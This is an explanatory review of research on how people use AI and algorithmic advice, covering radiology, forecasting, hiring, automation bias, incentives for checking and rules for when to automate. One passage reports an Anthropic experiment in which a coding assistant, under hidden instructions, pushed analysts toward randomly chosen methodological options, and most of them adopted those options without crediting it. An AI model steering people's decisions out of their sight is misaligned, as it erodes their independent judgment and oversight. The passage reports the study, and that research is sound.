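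The radiologists did not achieve this potential. Without the AI or the clinical history, their reported probabilities were on average 0.226 away from the correct answer (1 if the condition was present and 0 if it was not). With the AI's predictions, this error rose by 0.003, which is well within the margin of error. The advice did influence the radiologists, moving their probabilities about 18% closer to the AI's, and they took about 4% longer per patient when they had it. The clinical history, by contrast, reduced their error by 4.0%.

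The average effect was zero because gains in some cases offset losses in others. The AI helped when it was confident that a condition was absent and when the radiologist was unsure. It did harm when its prediction was uncertain, roughly between 20% and 60%, and when the radiologist was already confident that the condition was absent. About 48% of the radiologists became more accurate with the AI, but neither their experience nor their accuracy without it reliably predicted who would benefit.

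### Underweighting and double counting

Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists' opinions with and without the AI to work out how they had combined the evidence. Their model uses odds, which are the chance that a condition is present divided by the chance that it is absent:

log odds with advice = b × strength of the AI's evidence + d × log odds without advice

Someone who combined the evidence perfectly would give a weight of 1 to both the AI's evidence (b) and their own (d), and would count only the part of the AI's evidence that was new. The best estimates for the radiologists were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, so they gave the AI's evidence far less weight than their own. The model also fitted much better under the assumption that they treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, which means they double counted the information the two shared.

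Underweighting alone cannot make advice harmful. In an invented example, a doctor thinks a patient has a 20% chance of a disease (odds of 1 to 4) and would treat at any probability above 50%. An AI provides new evidence that should multiply the odds by 9, raising them to 9 to 4, or 69%. If the doctor gives the evidence half its proper weight on the log scale, the odds are multiplied by only 3, reaching 3 to 4, or 43%. The doctor does not treat, just as without the advice, so the advice is wasted but does no harm. If the evidence were strong enough to multiply the odds by 25, the same doctor would multiply them by 5, reach 56%, and treat. Full weight would give 86% and the same decision.

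A doctor who gives the advice too little weight adjusts their judgment in the right direction, but not far enough. So whenever the advice changes their decision, giving it full weight would have changed it too. Agarwal and colleagues prove this for any case in which the doctor still gives their own evidence full weight (d = 1). If seeing the advice also makes the doctor discount their own evidence, a borderline decision can change when it shouldn't. The estimate of d for these radiologists is 0.88, slightly below 1, so the result applies to them only approximately.

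Double counting is more dangerous because it can move a person's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose a condition appears in 15% of X-rays, about the rate in this experiment. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance of the condition at 40%, while the AI, which has analysed the same shadow, puts it at 30%. A radiologist who treats the prediction as independent evidence raises their estimate above 40%, because 30% is twice the usual rate. But the AI's figure already reflects the shadow and suggests it is less worrying than it looked, so the estimate should probably fall. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists in the experiment raised their estimates on average, although correct reasoning would have lowered them.

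The researchers then used the theory to sort the readings by how the advice should affect someone who double counts. They predicted that the AI would help in 25% of readings, and the average error in those fell by 0.095. They predicted harm in another 23%, because double counting would push the radiologist the wrong way, and the error rose by 0.042. They could make no firm prediction from the theory for the other 52%, where the error rose by 0.032. Weighted by their shares, the three effects add up to almost zero, so double counting is a plausible explanation for the missing gain. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to a radiologist without the AI or to the AI alone.

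The evidence for double counting is stronger than the evidence for severe underweighting. When the researchers first corrected the radiologists' probabilities for general over- or underconfidence, the version with double counting still fitted best. But the weight on the AI's evidence (b) rose to 0.60 and the weight on the radiologists' own evidence (d) fell to 0.64, so the two were almost equal.

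### How far the radiology result reaches

Carelessness is unlikely to explain the result, because the participants were about as accurate as the radiologists who had originally read the same X-rays, and a cash bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. But unlike the mammography trials, the experiment used past cases, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

How the AI compares with the radiologists depends heavily on the answer key. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them when the key was the five experts' verdicts, but only 43% to 48% when the researchers used the participants' own pooled readings instead. The second key may be unfair to the AI, since the participants made those readings without it. The finding that the AI's predictions didn't help radiologists on average is more secure, because with the participants' key, the predictions made them slightly worse.

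The gain from clinical history is less certain. The five experts had read the history, so a radiologist who also read it would tend to agree with them more, whether or not it led to a better diagnosis. The history produced no gain when measured against an answer key from participants who saw only the X-ray. But that key has the opposite bias, because it would mark a radiologist wrong for correctly using the history. The experiment doesn't show which key is closer to the truth, because most of these conditions have no definitive test.

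The AI is also old, as CheXpert dates from 2019 and Agarwal and colleagues first published their results in 2023. Radiologists could gain more from a more accurate system, but Amin and colleagues' model suggests that they might also fall further behind the AI alone. A system that also read the clinical history would use more of the information radiologists already have, so they would have more evidence to count twice.

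Practice might also have changed the result. Agarwal and colleagues don't mention the radiologists ever learning the correct answers, so the radiologists had little chance to discover that a prediction of 30% was often a reason to worry less. They knew that the AI used only the X-ray, but not how often its mistakes coincided with their own. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or sensibly but from a mistaken idea of how the AI worked. In the second case, telling radiologists the outcomes of their cases could correct that idea.

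## Why people override advice that beats their own judgment

The radiologists gave the AI's evidence much less weight than their own, although the AI was more accurate than most of them. Psychologists noticed the same reluctance decades earlier with statistical formulas. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared experts with simple statistical rules at predicting outcomes such as how students would perform and which prisoners would break parole. The rules did at least as well as the experts in almost all of the studies, and many experts refused to believe it.

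William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies of health and behaviour in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000). Formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, the formula was clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies and the expert in 6% to 16%. The rest were close to ties, but even then the formula has the advantage of taking up none of the expert's time.

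Meehl also described a case in which the expert should overrule the formula. Suppose an equation gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then his doctor reports that he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would abandon the prediction, because the equation doesn't account for broken legs.

Few facts are as decisive as a broken leg. The equation puts the odds that the professor stays at home at 1 to 9, so a new fact justifies an override only if it is more than nine times as likely on nights when he stays in as on nights when he goes out. A broken leg easily meets that standard. If a slight cold is twice as likely on nights when he stays in, the odds rise only to 2 to 9, an 18% chance, and the equation's prediction should stand. If the equation had put the chance of his going out at 98%, the fact would have to be more than 49 times as likely. Meehl, Robyn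 Dawes and David Faust later argued that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula find too many exceptions.

### How far people move towards advice

Many overrides are partial. A sales manager who expects to sell 100 units and then sees a model's forecast of 150 might settle on 120. Researchers measure the size of the move with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

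The manager's weight is 20/50, or 0.4. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, report that people usually move only 30% to 35% of the way towards advice. If an adviser is as accurate as they are and makes unrelated mistakes, they should move halfway, because averaging the two estimates cancels some of the error. If the adviser's typical error is half the size of theirs, they should move 80% of the way. If the two sets of errors also have a correlation of 0.5, they should move all the way, because their own estimate adds nothing.

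Giving little weight to an algorithm's advice does not prove that people dislike algorithms, because they also give too little weight to advice from other people.

### Losing confidence in a model after seeing it err

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments in which people chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's. In the first, 361 participants played admissions officers and used application data to predict how well real MBA students had done. Some made 15 practice forecasts and saw the right answer after each, some saw the model's forecasts and the answers, some did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then decided whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students.

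Participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, although it would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts. The same thing happened when participants ranked American states by number of airline passengers, though their errors were almost twice as large as the model's. Across the five experiments, 83% of those who saw both their own and the model's practice forecasts saw the model do better, but they were still among the least likely to choose it.

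Some loss of confidence was reasonable, because people began with unrealistic expectations. In one of the airline experiments, the control group expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right and expected to rank about 17 right themselves. The model actually got 6 right, and people got 2. But people held the model to a stricter standard. Seeing the model's mistakes reduced confidence in the model in all four experiments that tested this, while seeing a person's larger mistakes reduced confidence in the person in only one.

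The effect was not always large. Some participants in that airline experiment thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right. Among them, 63% of those who had not seen the model perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had.

Dietvorst and colleagues also asked participants how people and models differ. They thought the model weighed information more consistently, but that people were better at learning from mistakes and, in the admissions task, at spotting underrated candidates. Someone who believes this will expect to find exceptions that the model misses quite often.

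### A small amount of control

If people object to a model because they cannot correct it when it seems wrong, letting them change its forecasts should make them more willing to use it. The same three researchers tested this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). They asked 288 participants to predict high-school students' percentiles on a mathematics test, and told them a model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. The share rose to 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73% when they could replace any 10 of the 20 forecasts.

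How much control people had over a model hardly affected whether they chose it, as long as they had some. In a later experiment with 816 online participants, 47% chose a model they could not change, 71% chose one they could adjust by up to 10 percentiles, and 68% chose one they could adjust by up to 2. An adjustment of 2 percentiles makes little difference to a forecast that is typically off by 17.5 percentiles, and participants with that limit moved the forecasts by an average of 1.33.

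People with limited control over the model's forecasts were more accurate because more of them used the model. Freedom to make large changes could cancel this gain. In the airline task, 77% of people who could replace ten of the model's forecasts chose to use it, but the whole group was no more accurate than people offered a model they couldn't change, partly because its members changed some forecasts too much.

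These experiments made participants choose between a model they had to obey and no model at all, a choice most employees seldom face. Participants who could instead see the model's forecasts and use them however they liked stayed fairly close to them and avoided very large errors.

### When people prefer the algorithm

Logg and colleagues found what looks like the opposite result. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, gave them all the same advice (163 pounds), and let them guess again. Half read that the advice came from an algorithm, and half read that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm only averaged those guesses.

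The average weight of advice was 0.45 with the algorithm label and 0.30 with the human label. At those weights, someone who first guessed 143 pounds would end at 152 with the algorithm label and 149 with the human label. The man weighed 164 pounds, so the algorithm label made people more accurate, though even 0.45 is low for advice that averages 415 guesses.

The preference also appeared when people forecast the chart positions of songs (0.37 for the algorithm, 0.21 for people) and how attractive one stranger would find another (0.38 and 0.26). Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the attraction result, and on average the researchers expected people to trust the algorithm less than human advice. In another experiment, 39 of the 52 participants who could choose an adviser picked the algorithm over another participant.

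### Why the experiments disagree

Differences in what participants had seen explain much of the conflict. Logg and colleagues' participants never saw their adviser make a mistake. Neither did the control groups in the 2015 aversion experiments, and they too chose the model more often than the human forecaster. This explains less well why only 32% of participants chose the fixed model in the follow-up, since they had not seen it err either, though they had read that it was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. A stated error rate may put people off as a visible mistake does, but the experiments did not test this separately.

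It also matters whose judgment the algorithm would replace. Logg and colleagues repeated one of the aversion experiments without showing anyone's past performance, and varied whether the alternative to the algorithm was the participant's own estimate or a stranger's. The preference for the algorithm was weaker when the alternative was the participant's own estimate. Similarly, in the 2015 experiments, fewer people chose the model when forecasts had to be within 20 percentiles to earn money, instead of within 5. They were about as confident in the model, but more confident in themselves. Confidence in their own judgment cannot fully explain why people reject the model, because seeing errors also turned them against it when the alternative was another participant.

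Logg and colleagues found that national security professionals who made forecasts regularly relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. The findings on algorithm appreciation may therefore not apply to workplaces, where the person receiving the advice is usually a professional.

The effect of task type is less clear. Earlier research found that people preferred their friends' recommendations of books, films and jokes to an algorithm's, and that people imagining themselves as patients were more likely to follow a doctor than a computer. But people favoured the algorithm in the song and attraction experiments, which also concerned taste. One difference is that they were predicting other people's tastes, so their answers could be right or wrong. The preference for a doctor may not be a bias, since people could reasonably think the doctor's advice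 was better. Logg and colleagues avoided that problem by keeping the advice identical.

Language models let people read the adviser's reasoning as well as its answer, which the older experiments did not. The ChatBench workers still rejected GPT-4o's answers more often than they should have. But they had no human adviser for comparison, so it is unclear whether they distrusted a machine or simply favoured their own judgment.

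### Managers who overruled a hiring test

The forecasting participants had little chance of discovering an important fact that the model lacked, because they were given the same facts it used. A manager who has interviewed an applicant may know something that a test missed. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied whether managers at 15 firms used such knowledge well when hiring for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work.

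Applicants filled in an online questionnaire about their skills, personality and likely behaviour at work. An algorithm then rated them green (high potential), yellow or red. Firms encouraged managers to consider the rating but let them hire whom they liked. The data cover 445 managers, about 400,000 applicants and 91,000 hires after firms introduced the test.

The main measure of success was how long a new worker stayed. Half left within 99 days, after the firm had paid for several weeks of training. Among workers who had left by the end of the study, greens had stayed 12 days longer than yellows, and yellows 18 days longer than reds. Introducing the test also lengthened the average stay by about 15%, according to an early estimate, so the ratings contained useful information.

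Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one did. They compared managers who made many exceptions with managers who made few, because they could not check each exception directly without knowing how long the rejected applicant would have stayed. Managers who make more exceptions should end up with better workers if they depart from the test only when they know something it missed, but they can end up with worse workers if they also act on bias or mistaken beliefs.

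Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, even when choosing from similar pools of applicants. Among the roughly one-quarter of hires with data on output per hour, the researchers found no sign that these managers were accepting shorter tenure in exchange for more productive workers.

This evidence is weaker than a randomised trial would be. The data do not include job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned the job down would appear to have overruled the test. A manager might also make exceptions because one month's green applicants were unusually poor in ways the test did not record. Hoffman and colleagues tried to limit both problems with further comparisons but could not eliminate them.

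### Should people override less?

Even if overrides make decisions worse on average, some may make them better, so the average alone doesn't show that people should stop overriding. In an invented example, a model makes 100 yes-or-no decisions and gets 80 right.

| What the person overrides | Overrides | Errors corrected | Correct advice spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80% |
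| Cases with an important fact the model lacks | 6 | 5 | 1 | 84% |
| Those cases, plus others that feel wrong | 20 | 8 | 12 | 76% |

A study of the person in the last row would correctly find that overriding lowers accuracy by four points. Banning overrides would recover those four points, but overriding more selectively could recover them and add another four. Similarly, the hiring result suggests that managers who made many exceptions made too many, but not that making none would be best.

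An override can also be right in direction but wrong in size. Suppose a model forecasts sales of 100, a manager who has heard about a new customer raises the forecast to 140, and actual sales are 115. The manager's change increased the error from 15 to 25, although the news was real and useful. Limiting adjustments to 20 would have reduced the error to 5.

To find out whether people know something the model does not, a researcher can take cases where the model gave the same advice and check whether people's departures from it predict what happened. If sales tend to be higher when managers raise the forecast, the managers have useful information, even if they overreact to it. A stronger test would be to give the extra information, such as an interview, to a randomly chosen group of managers and compare the results of their overrides with those of the other managers. Comparing accuracy in overridden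 and accepted cases would be misleading, because people may step in mostly when a case is difficult and the model is also likely to be wrong.

Researchers also need to know what the person was trying to achieve, because an override that looks like a mistake may serve another goal, as it perhaps did for the lenders with the slider.

When staff can choose whether to use a model, forbidding them to override it can lead them to reject it. In the follow-up experiments, about half of the participants rejected the model when they couldn't change its forecasts. Most used it when they could adjust the forecasts by up to two percentiles, which left the forecasts almost unchanged.

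## Why people stop checking advice that is usually right

People can also make the opposite mistake and accept advice they should have rejected. More accurate systems make this more tempting, because each correct answer gives people a reason to check the next one less carefully.

Automation complacency means monitoring a system too little because it is usually right, as when a radiologist only glances at a scan because the AI has marked nothing on it. Automation bias means accepting automated advice instead of examining the evidence oneself, as when a radiologist sees a mark and calls the patient back without studying the marked tissue.

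Researchers also distinguish two kinds of mistakes that result from not checking. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no warning, as when a radiologist misses a tumour that the AI also missed. In an error of commission, a person does something wrong because the system recommended it, such as ordering a biopsy of healthy tissue.

### From control rooms and cockpits

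In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating an industrial process leaves its operators with a job people do badly. They have to watch for faults that almost never occur, while losing practice at running the process themselves. She wrote that even a motivated person cannot keep close watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. If the computer uses more information than a person can follow, the operator can judge only whether its results look acceptable.

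An accident two years later fits her description. When an engine on a China Airlines flight lost power, the autopilot compensated by lowering the left wing, which hid the problem from the crew. Once the crew disengaged the autopilot, the aircraft rolled to the right and dived.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students fly a simulated aircraft, some with a computer aid that monitored the instruments and some without. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to report, while students who had only the instruments missed 3%. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though accurate instruments in front of them contradicted it. These figures cover only the moments when the aid failed, so they don't show whether it did more harm than good overall.

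Professionals made the same mistakes. In a simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), every airline pilot who received a false engine-fire warning shut the engine down, although the pilots had insisted in interviews that they would only reduce its power to idle.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They concluded that complacency and bias affect experts as well as novices and that practice does not cure either. Complacency appears mostly when people are also doing other tasks, so Parasuraman and Manzey attribute it to where people direct their limited attention. On this view, complacency and bias overlap heavily, because someone who pays little attention to the evidence has little basis for contradicting the advice.

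### When a check is worth its cost

If attention is limited, checking everything is not always sensible. A check saves money only if

error rate × chance of catching the error × loss per error > cost of a check

Suppose a mistake costs $100, checking the AI's answers catches half of its errors, and each check costs $1 of a person's time. Checking then pays only if the AI is wrong more than 2% of the time. The table applies this rule to four invented systems.

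| AI's error rate | Cost of a case, unchecked | Cost of a case, checked | Cheaper choice | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10.00 | $6.00 | Check | 5% |
| 3% | $3.00 | $2.50 | Check | 1.5% |
| 1.9% | $1.90 | $1.95 | Don't check | 1.9% |
| 1% | $1.00 | $1.50 | Don't check | 1% |

Replacing the worst system with the best reduces the errors that get through from 5% to 1%, even though the person stops checking. But if the organisation moves from the system with a 3% error rate to the one with a 1.9% error rate, more errors get through than before, because the better AI is no longer worth checking. The organisation still gains because the cost per case falls from $2.50 to $1.90. In an experiment that measured only accuracy, people would appear to do worse with the better AI.

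If people also overturn some correct answers, the error rate at which checking starts to pay is higher than 2%.

Even so, people who apply the rule sensibly can stop checking too early, because they may not know the error rate. Without outcome feedback, they see only the errors they catch. If the AI is wrong in 3% of cases and a person catches half of its errors, that person sees errors in only 1.5% of cases and concludes that checking is a waste of time. Once they stop checking, they see even fewer errors, so nothing corrects the belief.

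An average error rate can also mislead people when the errors cluster in difficult cases. Suppose an AI makes 10 errors in 1,000 cases, 8 of them among 100 hard ones, and people catch half of the errors when they check. Checking every case costs $1,000 and prevents $500 of losses. Checking only the hard cases costs $100 and prevents $400, provided that people can tell which cases are hard and still catch half of the errors in them.

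The result of the rule also changes when the person checking does not bear the full loss. A reviewer spends their own time on a check, but the patient or the applicant suffers most of the harm from a mistake. If a $100 error costs the reviewer only $10, through a reprimand for example, checking is worth it to the reviewer only when the AI is wrong more than 20% of the time. Between 2% and 20%, the reviewer is better off not checking, although everyone else would benefit from the check.

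### Recruiters with a better and a worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested whether a more accurate AI makes people less careful. He had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 job applications for mathematical ability. The applications came from an international test of adult skills, so the true scores were known but not obvious from the résumés. Some recruiters worked alone, some had an AI that was right 75% of the time, and some had one that was right 85% of the time.

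The recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on each résumé. In the usual account of the experiment, which Ethan Mollick popularised in his book *Co-Intelligence*, they followed the AI blindly and therefore made worse decisions than recruiters with the worse AI.

The economist Jason Collins disputes this reading in *Human-AI collaboration* (2024). He calculates from the original paper's regression results that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time alone, 75.4% with the worse AI and 74.4% with the better one. These figures are close together and well below the better AI's own 85%. Collins argues that if recruiters with the better AI had accepted its advice without checking, they would have scored about 10 percentage points higher. He recommends taking recruiters out of simple prediction tasks like this one.

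The recruiters were right 74.4% of the time using an AI that was right 85% of the time, so they must have rejected at least about one in eight of its correct recommendations, and more if they also corrected some of its errors. They seem to have read the résumés less carefully, but they did not blindly follow the AI.

Evidence that the better AI made decisions worse is also thin. It comes from a measure that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, and Collins notes that the difference only just reached statistical significance, with extra controls. Dell'Acqua gave recruiters different accuracy figures for the two systems, but also told them that the better AI had made "a few" mistakes and the worse one "some", so either the numbers or the wording could have changed their behaviour. Collins doubts that the accuracy result would replicate but has more confidence in the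 finding on time and effort. If he is right on both points, the better AI reduced the time and effort recruiters spent without making them noticeably less accurate, though they were still less accurate than the AI alone.

### Doctors given wrong advice on purpose

In medicine, a missed error can do so much harm that checking is worthwhile even when errors are rare. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a rating that the researchers presented as an AI's. The suggested rating was right for all of the first 10 images and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

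| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped somewhat, but even the most experienced radiologists misrated more than half of the images for which the AI made a wrong suggestion. That group had only five members, so the estimate is imprecise. The radiologists had some reason to trust the system after it rated ten images in a row correctly, but ten cases are too few to judge an error rate well. An AI that is wrong 10% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of getting ten in a row right.

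The results do not show how closely the radiologists looked. Neighbouring BI-RADS categories can be hard to tell apart, so a radiologist who looked carefully might still have been swayed by a suggestion. The researchers also made 30% of the later suggestions wrong, so the experiment measures how much harm a wrong suggestion does, but not how often a real system would cause that harm.

Training in the weaknesses of AI did not remove the problem in a later trial. Ihsan Qazi, Ayesha Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual reference sources. For a randomly chosen half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors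 in the recommendations for three cases.

The doctors whose recommendations included planted errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the doctors with error-free recommendations. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7.3 to 20.7). Only half of the cases contained planted errors, so the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large. The doctors failed to filter out many of the errors, but the trial doesn't show that they would have done better alone, because no group worked without advice.

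### Analysts who adopted a random preference

All of these experiments use tasks assumed to have a correct answer. Professionals also choose among several defensible options, and their choice can determine the conclusion. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduces an experiment on such choices in *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (October 2026). *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports it in full.

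Fifty analysts who specialise in inferring cause and effect from data spent about an hour using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to estimate whether an advisory programme had made farms in a fictional cooperative more productive. They then recommended extending or ending the programme. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the choices they faced. For example, they could measure productivity by crop yield per hectare or per dollar of operating cost, and could count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produced more. They also had to choose a method of comparison and decide whether to assess all member farms or only those enrolled in the programme.

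For each of these four choices and for the final recommendation, a coin flip decided which option the analyst's assistant would favour. The analysts did not know this. The assistant had hidden instructions to argue honestly for that option and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it (Cornelißen, 2026, *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*).

The analysts chose the option the assistant favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Agreement ranged from 81% on which farms to include to 92% on how to measure productivity, according to Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*. Many analysts had probably not formed a view before they saw the assistant's, since Cornelißen reports that the assistant's view came first in 77% of the decisions. But the assistant also influenced analysts who had already taken a side. Mediafax's *Agenții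 AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that they switched in 60% of cases when the assistant disagreed with them and in 6% when it agreed.

Afterwards, 77% of the analysts repeated the assistant's arguments when they explained their choices, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the assistant in any answer, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the assistant's. These omissions don't necessarily mean the analysts were unaware of the assistant's influence, because people asked to justify a statistical method normally give reasons for it rather than say who suggested it. But a manager could not tell from these explanations how much of the analysis the assistant had decided.

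TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* objects that people who accept a sound and persuasive argument have not given up their independence. The checking rule also suggests that following the assistant was not a mistake for any single choice, because an analyst who considers both options reasonable has little to gain from comparing them at length.

The four choices had more effect in combination. The assistant's random preferences on them alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. Herdagdelen and colleagues call this analysis exploratory. The direct effect of the assistant's preference on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 percentage points, and not statistically significant in the main analysis (p = 0.069). A colleague who checked the finished work for errors would have found nothing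 wrong with the method, even though different random preferences could have reversed the recommendation.

The 86% probably overstates what happens in ordinary work. The experiment covered one task with invented data, the analysts were new to farming, and the researchers instructed the assistant to favor some options. They registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. But an assistant without such instructions isn't neutral either. In a separate test that Cornelißen describes, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs.

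The assistant may also have helped analysts work faster and make fewer serious errors. Another 11 analysts chose to work without it, and Mediafax reports that they took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for those who used it. Six of the 11 made serious methodological errors, compared with 3 of the 50 who used the assistant. The analysts who worked without it had less experience on average, so the experiment can't show how much of either difference was due to the assistant.

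### Paying people to check

If reviewers skip checks because someone else bears the loss, an employer can try paying them for correct answers. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, extend earlier work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon to prove that such payments become unaffordable as the AI improves.

In their model, the AI is wrong with probability p, and a worker who makes effort e catches the error with probability q(e). The final answer is therefore right with probability

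1 − p × (1 − q(e))

When p is small, this is close to 1 whatever the worker does, so a worker who never checks earns almost as much as one who does. Suppose, as before, that a check costs the worker $1 of effort and catches half of the errors. If the worker is paid R for each correct answer, checking is worthwhile only if R × p × 0.5 is more than $1. R must therefore exceed $20 if the AI is wrong 10% of the time, $200 if it is wrong 1% of the time, and $2,000 if it is wrong 0.1% of the time.

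Auditing a random sample of answers does not reliably show whether a worker checked them, because nearly all will be right either way. More elaborate payment formulas slow the rise in the cost of paying workers to check but cannot stop it. The proof assumes that pay never falls below zero, so it does not cover heavy fines for missed errors.

Yin and colleagues propose instead that the employer make the AI give a wrong answer in a small, known share of cases and pay the worker a bonus for each planted error they correct. If 5% of cases contain a planted error, the expected payment for checking one case is 0.05 × 0.5 × the bonus, so any bonus above $40 makes checking worthwhile. The employer can expect to pay about $1 a case, and this amount does not rise as the AI improves, because the bonus depends on planted errors, not real ones.

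This guarantee holds for rational workers who know the odds and cannot tell a planted error from an ordinary answer. If the planted errors are cruder than real ones, workers may learn to spot only the crude kind. If a worker misses a planted error, the employer has to catch it before it reaches a patient or customer.

Research on visual search suggests that planted cases could keep people alert as well as give them a reason to try. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered images like those from a baggage scanner. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. In later experiments by the same group, short bursts of images with many targets and immediate feedback led people to miss fewer targets afterward. None of these experiments involved advice from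 an AI.

Paying people to be accurate has worked less well on its own. The cash bonus in the chest X-ray experiment did not significantly change radiologists' accuracy. TecnoAndroid describes five experiments by Chiara Marcoccia, Valerio Capraro and Walter Quattrociocchi, in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always say they did not know. When the researchers showed them deliberately wrong AI suggestions, accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, and confidence nearly doubled. Rewards for right answers and penalties for wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly.

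The suggestions in those experiments were wrong by design, so anyone who rejected them would have gained, and a lack of incentives cannot be the whole explanation. The participants may have assumed that the AI was usually right, in which case paying them more would not have corrected that assumption. However, in an experiment reported in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), people made fewer errors when they had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

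An employer may still lose money by getting workers to check the AI's advice. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the planted errors in the example would lead workers to spend $1 worth of effort on each case to prevent an average of 50 cents in losses. The scheme would save money only if a real error cost more than $200.

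## When to show advice, withhold it or automate the case

When checking the AI's answers costs an employer more than the mistakes it would prevent, the employer can stop sending those cases to a person. But automating every case would lose what people know about the cases the AI handles poorly. An employer can let a person decide alone, let a person decide with advice, let the AI decide alone, or vary the arrangement from case to case. With selective automation, for example, the AI decides the cases in which its confidence is high and people decide the rest.

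### A rule for dividing the cases

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) offers a method for choosing whether to show advice, withhold it or automate the case in yes-or-no decisions. The method starts with an AI that gives a probability, x, that the answer is yes. This probability must be calibrated, meaning that the answer is yes in about 80% of the cases where the AI gives a probability of 80%.

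An AI deciding alone picks the likelier answer, so its chance of being right is x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. V(x) is the chance that a person decides correctly after seeing x. To get the most correct decisions, an organisation should automate a case when

max(x, 1 − x) > V(x)

The table applies the rule to two invented cases.

| AI's probability (x) | AI alone is right | Person who sees x is right, V(x) | Better choice |
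|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 95% | 90% | Automate |
| 0.60 | 60% | 70% | Send to a person |

If half of an organisation's cases are of each kind, people with advice get 80% right overall and the AI alone gets 77.5%. Dividing the cases gets 82.5%.

In the first case, the person could have been right 95% of the time by copying the AI. Someone who made the best use of the advice would never do worse than the AI, so automation improves accuracy only when people misuse advice. Agarwal and colleagues don't need to know whether the cause is carelessness, overconfidence or double counting, because V(x) reflects them all. But they must assume that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability shown, and not on how the AI words it or which other cases the person receives.

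Time changes the answer. Sending a case to a person saves money only if

(V(x) − max(x, 1 − x)) × loss per error > cost of the person's time

In the second case, the person lowers the error rate by ten percentage points. If each error costs $200, that saves an average of $20 per decision, far more than the $6 cost of six minutes of a loan officer's time at $1 a minute. If each error costs $50, the saving is only $5, so automating the case is cheaper even though it produces more mistakes.

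### Fact-checkers who saw the AI's confidence

To measure V(x), Agarwal and colleagues recruited 1,501 American adults online in July 2024 and asked each to judge whether 30 statements derived from Wikipedia were true. Participants saw a calibrated probability from GPT-4o, could search the web, and learned the right answer after each statement. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and greater accuracy raised their chance of winning $20.

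Participants were right 73.5% of the time and the AI alone 73.3%, but they did well on different statements. When the AI gave a probability of 50%, and so could only guess, participants were right 62% of the time. When it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, they overruled it too often and did worse than the AI. They also made less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement when it was certain than when it was at 50%.

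In September 2024, another 2,000 people judged eight statements under each of five arrangements, in random order. The table adds the AI alone for comparison. The times are averages over all statements, counting automated ones as zero.

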